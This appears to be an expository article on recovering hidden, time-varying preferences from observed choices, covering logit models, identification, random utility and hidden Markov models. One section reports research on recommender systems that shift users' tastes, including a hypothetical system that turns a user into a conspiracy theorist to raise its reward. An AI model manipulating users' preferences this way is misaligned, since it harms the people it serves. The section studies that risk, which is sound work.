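# Recovering a hidden, changing preference from observed choices

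## What does it mean to recover a changing preference from choices?

Economists have long inferred what people value from what they choose, because values cannot be observed directly. The simplest approach assumes that a person's preferences are fixed, so every choice is further evidence about the same thing. But preferences can change, as when someone who has been vegetarian for ten years starts to eat fish, or a listener tires of a band. The analyst then has to estimate how the preference changed over time, and may have only one choice as evidence for each moment. Economists, marketing researchers and statisticians have all worked on this problem. It also matters to artificial intelligence researchers because a recommender system or a chatbot can change its users' preferences.

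Suppose Ana opens a news app every morning. The app shows her a short list of articles, and she reads one. Each day's record contains only the list and the article she opened.

Ana's preference state, $u_t$, is what she values on day $t$. It can be a set of utilities (one number for each article) or a set of weights on features of articles, such as how much she cares for politics and how much for sport. The menu, $s_t$, is the list of articles she is shown, and $x_t$ is her pick. The notation comes from *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which describes each item by its features and models its value to the user as the weighted sum $u_t^\top x_t$. If Ana puts a weight of 2 on politics and 1 on sport, an article wholly about politics is worth 2 to her, and one split evenly between the two is worth 1.5. Her preference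 trajectory is the whole sequence $u_1, \dots, u_T$, none of which appears in the record.

### From a preference to a choice

The choice model gives $P(x_t \mid s_t, u_t)$, the probability of each pick from a menu given the preference state. The model is probabilistic because people make mistakes, and because small things the analyst never measures, such as a headline or a photograph, change many choices.

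The best-known choice model is the logit rule, the subject of McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*. Each option $i$ has a utility $V_i$. Add to each utility a random disturbance, drawn afresh every time from a certain bell-like distribution (the Gumbel), and let the person take the option with the highest total. The chance that she picks $i$ is then

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\mu V_i}}{\sum_j e^{\mu V_j}},$$

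where the sum runs over the menu and $\mu$ is a scale that governs how closely choices follow utilities. Suppose the menu holds one politics article worth 2 and one sport article worth 1, and $\mu = 1$. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, Ana reads the politics article with probability $7.39 / 10.11 \approx 0.73$. Utilities of 12 and 11 would give the same answer, because only the difference matters. The lecture slides in Transport and Mobility Laboratory's *Multinomial logit* work out the extremes: as $\mu$ falls towards zero every option becomes equally likely, and as $\mu$ grows without limit the person always takes the best one.

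### From a changing preference to a sequence of choices

The transition law gives the probability of tomorrow's preference state, given today's state and whatever else influences it. For Ana, its general form is $P(u_{t+1} \mid u_t, s_t, x_t)$, which allows the articles she saw, and the one she read, to change her tastes.

With both rules in hand, the probability of a sequence of choices follows by adding up over every path her tastes could have taken:

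$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \sum_{u_1,\dots,u_T} P(u_1)\,\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid s_t, u_t)\,\prod_{t=1}^{T-1} P(u_{t+1}\mid u_t, s_t, x_t).$$

The formula takes the menus as given. This causes no problem if the app builds each menu only from earlier menus and choices, because its rule for making menus then doesn't depend on $u_t$ and multiplies the probability of every hidden path by the same factor. If $u_t$ takes continuous values, an integral replaces the sum.

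A two-day example shows what the sum does. Each day, Ana is in either a politics state or a sport state. In the politics state she picks politics over sport with probability 0.73, and in the sport state she picks sport over politics with the same probability. She is equally likely to start in either state, and she stays in the same state the next day with probability 0.9. She reads politics on Monday and sport on Tuesday.

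| Hidden path | Probability of the path together with the two choices | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| politics, politics | 0.088 | 43% |
| sport, sport | 0.088 | 43% |
| politics, sport | 0.027 | 13% |
| sport, politics | 0.004 | 2% |

The total is 0.207. It is much more likely that Ana's tastes stayed the same and one of her two picks went against them than that she switched from politics to sport, as the record might suggest. Under the model, the probability of that switch is 13 per cent. This result depends heavily on the inputs. If her choices followed her tastes more closely, or her tastes were more volatile, the same two clicks would be much stronger evidence of a change. The analyst therefore needs the choice model and the transition law to interpret the clicks, but has to estimate them, at least in part, from the clicks.

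### What unlimited data would settle

The question of identification is whether the analyst would know the transition law if the app recorded Ana, and a million people like her, indefinitely. It comes before any choice of statistical technique. In *A general theory of identification*, Basse and Bojinov (2020) distinguish statistical inference, which is about how to learn from data, from identification analysis, which is about what can be learned from them. They trace the distinction to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who coined "identifiability" in 1949 for the limits that remain even with infinitely many observations.

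Two models are observationally equivalent if they give every observable sequence of choices the same probability. A quantity is identified if it has the same value in all observationally equivalent models within the class the analyst has assumed. The scale $\mu$ in the logit rule is not identified, because doubling $\mu$ and halving every utility leaves the probability of every pick from every menu unchanged. Observing more of Ana's mornings could not distinguish the two versions, so analysts set $\mu$ to 1.

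Yet in both versions Ana likes politics better than sport, so the order of her tastes is identified even though their size is not. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (2026), a statistical paper on what can be learned about one observation scheme from another, generalizes this by counting a quantity as identified if it has the same value in every model that generates the same distribution of data, however much of the rest of the model remains undetermined. Requiring the whole model to be identified is therefore often stricter than necessary.

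Estimation deals with finite data. Over thirty mornings, Ana's share of politics articles might be 0.6 or 0.85 when the true probability is 0.73, and more mornings would bring the share closer to that probability. More mornings would not help with $\mu$, because it is not identified. Lewbel (2018) points out in *The Identification Zoo* that a parameter that is not identified has no consistent estimator, meaning no procedure that converges to the true value as data accumulate. Even when a quantity is identified, estimating it can take more choices than any one person will make in a lifetime.

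Lewbel makes two further points that matter for Ana. First, identification always requires a model, even in a clean experiment, because some assumption has to connect the records to the thing of interest. Second, identification starts from a judgement about what the data could reveal. With independent records from many people, the analyst can hope to learn the full distribution of what people do. With a single record over time, the distribution may change from one period to the next, so it is safer to count only on learning stable features such as transition probabilities.

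A weaker standard, generic identification, allows identification to fail for some parameters, as long as they form a set of measure zero (roughly, a parameter drawn at random would almost never be one of them). Important results on hidden Markov models, in which $u_t$ moves among a few possible values, establish generic identification.

### Four things to recover

Recovering a preference can mean recovering any of four objects, and data that identify one may not identify the others.

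One is the choice model, which describes how closely Ana's picks follow her tastes on the day. To estimate it, an analyst would want many picks from varied menus within a period too short for her tastes to change, say twenty choices at one sitting. The app collects only one pick a day, so an odd choice may equally be a slip or a change in taste. Carroll and colleagues assume that they know the form of the choice model and leave only the dynamics to be learned, though they also test how their method performs when the assumed form is wrong. In some settings, the choice model also changes. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study a person who is still learning how to serve her fixed goals, so her behaviour changes without any change in her preference. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring the goals and show that in other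 cases no guarantee is possible.

The transition law describes how a preference changes from one day to the next, so learning it requires sequences of choices. One long sequence is enough if the law stays the same throughout and Ana moves between states often enough. If she drifts from politics to sport once and never goes back, ten thousand mornings contain only one change, which is too few to estimate a rate. Many short sequences from different people contain many changes, but they help only if those people share a law or differ in ways the analyst has modelled.

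The app's operator, or a government, may care less about Ana than about the distribution of preference trajectories in a population. Suppose half of all readers favour politics on Monday and half favour it on Tuesday. It could be that nobody changed or that everybody did, and separate surveys on the two days cannot distinguish these cases, however large the surveys are. The analyst needs a panel, which follows the same people over time. *Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior* (Kashaev, Aguiar and colleagues, 2023) uses panels of choices and menus. In its dynamic random utility model, each person draws a utility function every period and picks the best option under it, and the draws may be correlated over time in any way. An earlier version, *Nonparametric Analysis of Dynamic Random Utility Models* (Kashaev and Aguiar, 2022), shows that panels connect Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem, which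 tests a consumer's choices over time, with the framework of Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter, which works with cross-sections of choice. In the 2023 application, static utility maximisation failed to explain the population's behaviour, but the dynamic model could explain it. This is evidence that some distribution of changing utilities fits the data, though it is harder to establish whether only one does.

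A distribution of trajectories also contains less information than a transition law. It describes the paths people's tastes took under the menus they happened to see, and it may group together people whose tastes change by quite different rules.

The last thing to recover is Ana's own trajectory. Only her own choices bear directly on it, and more data do not help in the usual way, because each new morning adds an unknown $u_t$ along with an observation. If her tastes change slowly, her choices on nearby mornings can help estimate $u_t$. But even an analyst who knew the choice model and the transition law exactly would normally get only probabilities over her possible paths, like those in the table.

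### When the system can change the person

Much of the economic literature would treat Ana's tastes as changing on their own. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (2026) describes continuous-time dynamic random utility as a model in which the hidden preference evolves exogenously, and past choices carry information about it but don't affect how it changes. That assumption may not hold for a news app. If a month of sport-heavy menus makes Ana keener on sport, then the transition law should depend on $s_t$, and whoever designs the menus is partly choosing her future tastes.

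Carroll and colleagues argue that designers should estimate such shifts before they deploy a new recommender, using logs of how people behaved under older ones. But those logs may not be enough to identify the transition law. Suppose one law says that Ana's liking for sport grows by a fixed amount every day whatever she sees, and another says that it grows by that amount only on days when the menu is heavy with sport. If the old app showed her a sport-heavy menu every day, the two laws give identical probabilities to everything in the log. Their predictions differ when a new app shows her something else, which is the case the designer wants to predict. Even complete knowledge of Ana's past trajectory would not show which law is right. A log with varied menus would help, so Carroll and colleagues hope to use data gathered under many different recommenders.

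The same gap opens in a more general model of AI systems and the people they serve. A Markov decision process, the standard formal description of an agent acting over time, has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function whose expected total the agent tries to maximise. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward function move as well. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process is a tuple

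$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, \mathcal{T}, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta\in\Theta} \rangle.$$

Here $S$ contains the states of the outside world, $A$ the system's actions, and $\Theta$ the possible reward parameters. The reward function $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ scores each transition as a person with parameter $\theta$ would. The transition function $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the joint probability of the next world state and the person's next parameter, given the current ones and the system's action. In this tuple, $s$ is a state of the world, and Ana's menu would be the action $a_t$. The parameter $\theta_t$ corresponds to $u_t$ but includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences.

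In their example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob scores that action at −100 in his natural state and at +100 once converted. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so over three or more steps its best policy is to convert him and keep showing him the content. Whether that policy scores well depends on $\mathcal{T}$. If the content had no effect on Bob's tastes, the system would lose 100 on every step.

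Carroll and colleagues take the reward functions and their dynamics as known, but acknowledge that in practice someone would have to learn them. They sketch a method that pools people who are in the same condition, learns one reward function for each condition, and fits the transition function to a large set of trajectories, assuming that everyone's condition changes by the same law. The method also assumes that the trajectories include each person's $\theta_t$, but Ana's app has only her menus and clicks.

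## Why can different preference histories produce the same choices?

If Ana's preference can change in any way from one day to the next, then any record of menus and clicks can be explained by saying that each morning she liked best whatever she opened. Suppose she picked politics over sport on 22 of 30 mornings. Under a logit model with a fixed taste, where she picks politics with probability 0.73, that sequence had a probability of about three in a hundred million. If instead her utility for the article she opened exceeded the other's by 5 every morning, each pick had a probability of 0.993, and the sequence had a probability of 0.82. The changing-preference explanation would fit better even if her taste were fixed, because it can fit any sequence equally well. For the same reason, it can't predict what she will pick on the thirty-first morning.

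### The smallest change that explains the data

One response is to find the smallest change in tastes that would explain a person's choices, which economists can do when they observe prices. Imagine a smoker who spends £10 a week. In the first year tobacco costs £2 a unit and food £1, and she buys 4 units of tobacco and 2 of food. In the second year the prices are swapped, and she buys 2 units of tobacco and 4 of food. Each year she could have bought the other year's basket for only £8, but she chose not to. If she always prefers more to less, no fixed preference can produce both choices.

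A weaker taste for tobacco can explain her purchases. If she acted in the second year as though tobacco cost more than £2 a unit, the first basket would no longer have looked cheaper than the one she bought. Her taste for tobacco, measured by what she would pay, must therefore have fallen by more than £1 a unit. A fall of £5 or £50 would explain the purchases equally well, so the data establish a minimum size for the change but no maximum.

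Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, turn this reasoning into a general method. They give the consumer a fixed base utility $v(q)$ over baskets $q$ and add a term $\alpha_t z$, where $z$ is the quantity of tobacco and $\alpha_t$ is the taste shift in period $t$. A set of purchases fits the model if numbers $v_t$, $\alpha_t$ and $\lambda_t > 0$ exist such that, for every pair of periods $s$ and $t$,

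$$v_s - v_t + \alpha_t(z_s - z_t) \le \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (q_s - q_t),$$

together with $\alpha_t \le \lambda_t p_t^{z}$, where $p_t^z$ is the price of tobacco. Here $p_t$ is the list of prices and $\lambda_t$ the value of an extra pound. The main inequality requires that the basket from period $s$ offer no more extra utility in period $t$ than its extra cost would justify.

Assuming that only the taste for one good changes rules out almost nothing. Adams and colleagues prove that if the consumer buys a different quantity of tobacco in every period, any purchases can be explained by some series of shifts in the taste for tobacco. The proof uses the imaginary price from the smoker's example. If that price is high enough in every period, the comparison between any two baskets depends only on which has more tobacco. A ranking by quantity can't be circular, so no contradictions remain.

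Since some explanation always exists, the method picks the one that minimises $\sum_t \alpha_t^2$. The study applied it to Britain's Family Expenditure Survey, at two-year intervals from 1980 to 2000, for people who were 25 to 35 in 1980. It separated those who had left school at the legal minimum age from those who had stayed on, and within each group it followed the 55th, 65th and 75th percentiles of the share of spending on tobacco, labelled light, moderate and heavy smokers. Tobacco became much more expensive relative to other goods over these years. At the spending levels the method uses, the moderate smokers' tobacco share fell from 8.3 to 6.7 per cent in the less educated group and from 3.6 to 0.6 per cent in the more educated one.

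Prices alone could not explain the fall in any group. Among light and moderate smokers, tastes moved further away from tobacco for the more educated than for the less educated, while the difference by education was not statistically significant for heavy smokers. In a further split by how much people drank, which left out light smokers, the difference by education remained significant only for moderate smokers who drank little.

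These are minimum changes, so the true ones may have been much larger. The survey drew new households each time, so the result also depends on Adams and colleagues' assumption that changing tastes never reorder people within an education group. If a heavy smoker quit while a non-smoker in the same group started smoking just as much, the distribution of smoking would stay the same and the method would find no change.

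### Two populations that no menu can tell apart

That sort of exchange can stay hidden even when the analyst sees choices from every possible menu. Peter Fishburn published the standard example in 1998, and Turansick (2021) builds a general result on it in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*. Readers rank four articles, a, b, c and d, from best to worst. In population 1, half the readers rank them abcd and half rank them badc. In population 2, half rank them abdc and half rank them bacd. Each reader always picks their highest-ranked article on the menu.

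| Menu | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both a and b, with or without c and d | half pick a, half pick b | half pick a, half pick b |
| Only one of a and b, with c, d or both | everyone picks a or b, whichever is there | everyone picks a or b, whichever is there |
| Only c and d | half pick c (the abcd readers), half pick d | half pick c (the bacd readers), half pick d |

Those rows cover all eleven menus with at least two articles, and the two populations have the same choice shares on every menu. They differ only in which preferences occur together. Readers who prefer a to b also prefer c to d in population 1, but prefer d to c in population 2. Choice shares show how many readers prefer a to b and how many prefer c to d, but not how many hold both preferences.

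If the readers hold population 1's rankings on Monday and population 2's on Tuesday, every reader has changed her preference, because no ranking appears in both populations. An analyst who compares Monday's choice shares with Tuesday's would find no difference, even with perfect data on every menu.

What shares do settle is known exactly. Jean-Claude Falmagne showed in 1978 that two populations produce the same shares on every menu if and only if they agree on the following quantity for every article $x$ and every set $A$ containing it: the fraction of people who rank everything outside $A$ above $x$, and $x$ above everything else in $A$. It follows from the shares by addition and subtraction:

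$$q(x, A) = \sum_{A' \supseteq A} (-1)^{|A' \setminus A|}\, P_{A'}(x),$$

where $P_{A'}(x)$ is the share that picks $x$ from menu $A'$. For article c and the set {c, d}, half the readers pick c from {c, d}, and nobody picks it once a or b is present, so $q = 1/2$ in both populations.

These fractions determine the whole distribution of rankings when there are three options or fewer, but often not when there are four or more. Turansick proves that the distribution is not unique exactly when two of its rankings have the same options in a top group but order both that group and the remaining options differently. The analyst can then swap the lower parts of the two rankings, as Fishburn did with cd and dc, without changing any share. Caradonna and Turansick (2024), in *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model*, add that a finite chain of such swaps connects any two populations with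 identical shares, so the problem arises, in effect, only through swaps like Fishburn's.

Different distributions of rankings commonly produce the same choices in practice, because the logit rule gives every ranking some probability. If four articles are equally attractive, each of the 24 rankings has a probability of 1/24. Shifting the probability of abcd to abdc, and that of badc to bacd, leaves every menu's choice shares unchanged. An analyst who assumes the logit model can still identify its utilities, up to scale and a constant, but choices that fit the model perfectly are also consistent with populations it doesn't describe.

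Analysts can restore uniqueness by restricting which rankings are allowed or how they combine. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 2006 that the distribution is unique if the options are lotteries and everyone maximises expected utility. However, *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) finds that uniqueness fails again under several weaker theories of choice under risk. Another approach, which *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) attributes to Suleymanov, admits only "branching-independent" distributions. For any choice shares that random utility can explain, exactly one such distribution fits. For the four articles, branching independence selects a third population with a quarter of the readers on each of the four rankings, which is wrong if the readers really belong to population 1 or 2. Chambers and Turansick, in *The limits of identification in discrete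 choice*, show that as the number of options grows, the fraction of possible rankings that an identified model can admit tends rapidly to zero.

### What following the same people adds

Panel data can distinguish Fishburn's populations if tastes stay the same for long enough. Suppose everyone is shown {a, b} on Monday and {c, d} on Tuesday, and nobody's taste changes overnight. Readers who opened a on Monday will then open c on Tuesday in population 1 and d in population 2.

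However, we would also see a followed by d if everyone started in population 1 and reversed her order of c and d overnight. To check this, the app could show some readers {c, d} on both days and others {a, b} on both days. If everyone repeats her choice, that rules out the overnight reversal. If each reader instead drew a new ranking every morning, independently of the day before, Monday's choice would not help predict Tuesday's. Following individuals would then add nothing to the shares, because a panel helps only to the extent that preferences persist.

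Panel data can also refute models of changing preference, even models that let utilities change in any way. *Dynamic Random Utility* (Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2019) assumes that what people see and choose does not affect their utilities. Past choices still predict later ones, but the model limits how.

Suppose one group of consumers chooses between brands x and y, an identical group chooses among x, y and z, and 60 per cent choose x in both groups. The presence of z has then drawn customers only from y, so the people who chose x are of the same kind in both groups. When both groups later face the same menu, the earlier buyers of x must choose in the same proportions. If they don't, merely seeing z has affected later behaviour, and no process of the assumed kind can explain the data. Such an effect would matter to someone who suspects a news app of changing its readers, and it can't be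 detected from the overall share choosing each option.

Such comparisons require care, because people who made different earlier choices may have different preferences. Frick and colleagues imagine two schools. Parents at the first can keep their child at home after school, pay for a private centre or use the school's own programme. The second school has no programme, so parents there have only the other two options. The private centre is chosen by 30 per cent of parents at the first school and 20 per cent at the second. In a single population, adding an option could never raise another option's share. But different parents chose each school, so the figures are consistent with every parent maximising their own utility.

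*Correlated choice* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and Turansick, 2024) gives an example in which each day's shares look ordinary but the panel cannot be explained. On Monday a reader sees either {e, f} or {g, h}, and on Tuesday either {a, b} or {c, d}. Each article gets half the clicks whenever it appears, whatever the menu on the other day. The pairs of clicks are as follows.

| Monday's menu | Tuesday's menu {a, b} | Tuesday's menu {c, d} |
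|---|---|---|
| {e, f} | e then a, or f then b | e then c, or f then d |
| {g, h} | g then a, or h then b | g then d, or h then c |

Suppose each reader has one fixed rule for Monday and another for Tuesday, and neither rule depends on the other day's menu. Anyone who would pick g from {g, h} would pick a from {a, b}, anyone who would pick a would pick e from {e, f}, and anyone who would pick e would pick c from {c, d}. Readers who pick g should therefore go on to pick c, but in the panel they pick d. So the menu on one day must affect what readers choose on the other.

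A form of Fishburn's problem also arises when choices are observed on two days. Chambers and colleagues ask when such a panel is consistent with some distribution over pairs of rankings, one for each day. Each day's shares must not depend on the other day's menu, and a two-day version of Falmagne's fractions must never be negative. These two necessary conditions are also sufficient if at least one day's shares determine a unique distribution of rankings. If neither day's shares do, data can meet both conditions and still not be consistent with any distribution over pairs of rankings.

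### Has the taste grown, or has the noise shrunk?

Turn now to a difficulty that would remain if every reader were identical. Ana picks politics over sport with probability 0.73 in January and 0.88 in June. Under the logit rule, the logarithm of the odds between options $i$ and $j$ is

$$\log \frac{P_t(i)}{P_t(j)} = \mu_t\,(V_{it} - V_{jt}),$$

so the choices reveal only the product on the right. It was 1 in January and 2 in June. Either the utility difference doubled, and Ana has become keener on politics, or $\mu$ doubled, and the same taste now governs her choices more closely because she pays more attention or the headlines have become clearer. Within one month, setting $\mu$ to 1 merely picks a unit of measurement. Setting it to 1 in both months is an assumption about Ana, namely that the noise in her choices has stayed the same.

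Adding a third kind of article lets us answer part of the question. If politics, sport and cooking have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 in January, we can compare two accounts of their utilities in June.

| | Politics | Sport | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| June, if the noise halves | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| June, if politics becomes worth 1 more | 84% | 11% | 4% |

Halving the noise and a new enthusiasm for politics both raise the probability that Ana chooses politics over sport to 0.88, but only halving the noise also makes her favour sport over cooking more strongly. Within each month, $\mu_t$ cancels out of a ratio of utility differences, such as politics minus sport divided by sport minus cooking. This ratio stays at 1 if only the noise changes and rises to 2 if Ana's taste for politics grows. So a change in the ratio is evidence that relative tastes changed, whether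 or not the noise did. If the ratio stays the same, Ana's noise may have halved, or all her utility differences may have doubled.

Choices don't determine the zero point of the utilities either. If politics gains 1, the utilities of politics, sport and cooking become 3, 1 and 0. If sport and cooking each lose 1 instead, they become 2, 0 and −1. The differences between options are the same in both cases, so the choices are too. Ana may have come to like politics more or the other two less, and further menus drawn from these articles would not distinguish the two. The analyst could distinguish them with an option whose value is known to be fixed. Without one, only changes relative to the other options are meaningful. If the noise is the same in both months, the analyst can compare the sizes of the gaps and find that the gap between politics and sport is twice as large in June as in January.

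### What response times add

Additional data can separate a stronger preference from a more careful choice. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the time people take to choose between two answers from language models. Developers use these choices to train the models. The paper describes each decision with the drift-diffusion model from psychology, which applies equally well to Ana.

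In that model, evidence accumulates as a random walk in continuous time. It drifts towards the better option at speed $v$, the utility difference, and the person decides when it reaches $b$ or $-b$. A higher boundary $b$ means a more cautious decision. The probability of choosing the better option is $1/(1+e^{-2bv})$, which is the logit rule with $\mu = 2b$, so choices alone determine only the product $bv$. The average decision time is $(b/v)\tanh(bv)$, which depends on $b$ and $v$ separately.

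If $b = 1$ and $v = 0.5$ in January, the choice probability is 0.73 and the average time is 0.92 in the model's units. Doubling either Ana's caution $b$ or her preference $v$ raises the probability to 0.88, but her average time rises to 3.05 if her caution doubles and falls to 0.76 if her preference doubles.

Echenique and colleagues estimate the boundary from the fastest decisions, whose frequency depends mainly on how much evidence must accumulate before a choice. They then give each choice a weight based on its response time, so that the weighted choices average to the mean utility difference. This works even if people's preferences differ and each anonymous person makes only one choice. On simulated data, and on a real dataset of choices between earlier and later rewards, the method did as well as one given the boundary. An estimator that used only choices stayed biased however much data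 was used.

The method assumes that everyone shares the same boundary and that the drift-diffusion model is right. It also fixes the randomness of the accumulating evidence at one. If that randomness could differ between January and June, the ambiguity would return, because multiplying the drift, the boundary and the randomness by the same number changes neither the choices nor the response times. News apps pose a practical problem too, because the time before a click includes time spent reading headlines. The method also estimates an average across people, so it would miss a change in which half the readers become keener on politics and the other half lose interest to the same degree.

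## What can be recovered when the preference has a few possible states?

A preference that can change in any way is consistent with every record of choices, so an analyst can learn about it only by restricting how it changes. The standard restriction is the hidden Markov model, which assumes that Ana is always in one of a few preference states, that tomorrow's state depends only on today's, with fixed probabilities, and that each pick depends only on her state that morning. Suppose that the app offers her one politics article and one sport article every day, so that the menu stays the same.

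### Two states and two options

In the earlier two-day example, with its politics and sport states, the analyst knew the probabilities. Now the analyst has to learn the probability $a$ that Ana opens the article her state favours and the probability $q$ that she stays in the same state overnight. Both states are still equally likely on the first morning.

Let $z_t$ be $+1$ when Ana is in the politics state and $-1$ when she is in the sport state, and code her pick $x_t$ in the same way. In the politics state her pick averages $a - (1-a) = 2a-1$, and in the sport state it averages the negative of that. Writing $m = 2a-1$, the average pick given her state is $m z_t$. Similarly, with $r = 2q-1$, her state $k$ days ahead averages $r^k z_t$. Given her states, her picks on two days are independent, and each pick averages zero overall, so the covariance of picks $k$ days apart is

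$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_t, x_{t+k}) = m^2\, \mathbb{E}[z_t z_{t+k}] = m^2 r^k.$$

The probability that she opens the same kind of article on both days is $(1 + m^2 r^k)/2$.

Two mornings reveal only the product $m^2 r$, and very different readers can share it.

| $a$ | $q$ | Same pick one day later | Covariance two days apart | Same pick two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
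| 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.102 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.944 | 0.66 | 0.284 | 0.64 |

The first reader goes against her taste one morning in ten and changes state about one night in four. The second never goes against her taste but changes state one night in three. The third goes against hers one morning in five and changes state about one night in eighteen. All three repeat the previous day's pick 66 per cent of the time.

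Choices from a third morning distinguish them. Dividing the two-day covariance by the one-day covariance gives $r$, and dividing the square of the one-day covariance by the two-day covariance gives $m^2$. For the first reader, $r = 0.16/0.32 = 0.5$, so $q = 0.75$, and $m^2 = 0.32^2/0.16 = 0.64$, so $m$ is 0.8 or $-0.8$. A fourth morning tests the model, which requires a three-day covariance of 0.08. If the covariances levelled off instead of halving each day, the model would be wrong, possibly because of fixed differences between readers.

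The method fails in two cases. If $m = 0$, Ana's picks are coin flips whatever her state, and $q$ could be anything. If $r = 0$, she draws a new state every night, her picks are again coin flips, and $a$ could be anything. An analyst who sees coin flips can't tell a reader with no preference between the articles from one with strong preferences that are redrawn every night.

These failures occur only on two lines in the square of possible values of $a$ and $q$, so the model is generically identified (up to a swap of the two states). But estimation becomes difficult well before the parameters reach those lines. With $a = 0.55$ and $q = 0.9$, Ana repeats her pick 50.4 per cent of the time, and an analyst would need over 60,000 pairs of mornings for the difference from 50 per cent to reach two standard errors. The analyst would need about 1,200 pairs to tell the first two readers in the table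 apart by their two-day repeat rates.

### Which state is which?

The two solutions for $m$ correspond to $a = 0.9$ and $a = 0.1$. With $a = 0.1$, the "politics state" is the one in which Ana opens sport nine times out of ten, so the two solutions describe the same reader with the state names swapped. Statisticians call this label swapping. Three states can be named in six ways, and $K$ states in $K!$ ways.

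Outside knowledge about the transitions sometimes shows which state is which. If sport phases are known to be shorter than politics phases, the less persistent state must be the sport state. In the symmetric example both states are equally persistent, so even an analyst who knew $q$ exactly could not tell which was which. De Castro, Gassiat and Lacour (2015), in *Minimax adaptive estimation of nonparametric hidden Markov models*, state that in general, when the transition law is known, the only remaining ambiguity is among relabellings that leave that law unchanged.

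The analyst usually labels the state with more politics picks "likes politics". This assumes a choice model in which Ana more often opens what she values more. Suppose the data reveal two states, in which she opens politics with probability 0.9 and 0.6. Suppose also that the politics article always appears at the top of the screen, and that this position adds 1 to the log-odds of her picking it. The log-odds are 2.2 in the first state and 0.4 in the second. Subtracting the position effect leaves 1.2 and −0.6, so Ana prefers sport in the second state even though she opens politics more often. If the layout never changes, the analyst can't determine the size of the position effect from her choices, however many mornings are observed.

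### Why three mornings are enough

The covariance calculation used the symmetry of the example. A more general argument needs only the fact that, in a hidden Markov model, Monday's pick doesn't help predict Wednesday's among readers who share the same state on Tuesday. The three picks therefore each give separate evidence about Tuesday's hidden state.

For a large panel of readers with $a = 0.9$ and $q = 0.75$, the analyst can compute the following shares of the whole panel.

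| Monday's and Wednesday's picks | All readers | Those who also opened politics on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| politics, politics | 0.29 | 0.225 |
| politics, sport | 0.21 | 0.105 |
| sport, politics | 0.21 | 0.105 |
| sport, sport | 0.29 | 0.065 |

Each column is a blend of two patterns, one for each state on Tuesday. Readers in the politics state on Tuesday open politics with probability $0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.7$ on each of Monday and Wednesday, and readers in the sport state do so with probability 0.3. Within each pattern, the Monday and Wednesday picks are independent. The columns differ only in the weights on the two patterns. The weights are 0.5 and 0.5 in the first column. They are 0.45 and 0.05 in the second, because 90 per cent of readers in the politics state and 10 per cent of those in the sport state opened politics on Tuesday.

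The analyst next subtracts $\lambda$ times the first column from the second, so the weights become $0.5(0.9 - \lambda)$ and $0.5(0.1 - \lambda)$. The politics readers drop out at $\lambda = 0.9$ and the sport readers at $\lambda = 0.1$, leaving a single pattern in each case. The analyst can recognise a single pattern without knowing the weights, because independence makes the product of its first and last entries equal the product of its middle two. At $\lambda = 0.9$ the entries are −0.036, −0.084, −0.084 and −0.196, and both products are 0.007056. The two products are equal only when $\lambda$ is 0.9 or 0.1, so these must be the probabilities of opening politics in the two states.

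The transition law follows from what remains. At $\lambda = 0.9$ the first two entries are in the ratio 3 to 7, so readers in the sport state on Tuesday open politics on Wednesday with probability 0.3. That probability would be 0.1 if they all stayed in the sport state and 0.9 if they all left it, so three quarters must have stayed. If either $a$ or $q$ were one half, Monday's and Wednesday's picks would be independent in both columns. Every $\lambda$ would then pass the test, so the argument would not work.

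Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin (2013), in *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable*, prove the corresponding theorem for any known number of states. Three consecutive observations determine the transition law and the choice probabilities, up to the names of the states, under three conditions:

- The hidden chain is stationary, meaning that the share of readers in each state stays the same from day to day.
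- The transition matrix has full rank, so no state's row of next-day probabilities is a weighted combination of the other rows (the weights may be negative).
- The choice distributions are linearly independent, so no state's choice probabilities are a weighted combination of those of the other states.

The theorem assumes no particular formula for the choice probabilities, such as the logit rule. It relies on the dependence between days. If each morning's state were independent of the last, the analyst would learn only the overall shares of politics and sport, which many different pairs of states could produce.

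### More states than options

The condition on choice distributions fails whenever there are more states than options. Suppose Ana can also be indifferent, so that she opens politics with probability 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1 in her three states. Her choice probabilities when indifferent are the average of those in the other two states, so we can't tell a crowd of indifferent readers from an even mix of politics and sport enthusiasts by their choices on a single morning.

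If states rarely change overnight, a run of picks can separate states that a single pick can't. Over two mornings, an indifferent reader opens one article of each kind half the time, while an enthusiast for either kind does so only 18 per cent of the time.

Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables*, build on this idea by enlarging two of the three views. The past and the future each become a block of $b$ mornings, while the present is still one morning. They then apply a theorem that Joseph Kruskal proved in the 1970s about splitting a three-way table into simple patterns. Kruskal also pointed out that a two-way table has no unique split when there are two or more hidden classes, which is why two mornings could not separate the readers in the first table.

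For $K$ states and $n$ options, Allman and colleagues prove that $2b+1$ consecutive picks generically identify a stationary model, up to labels, if

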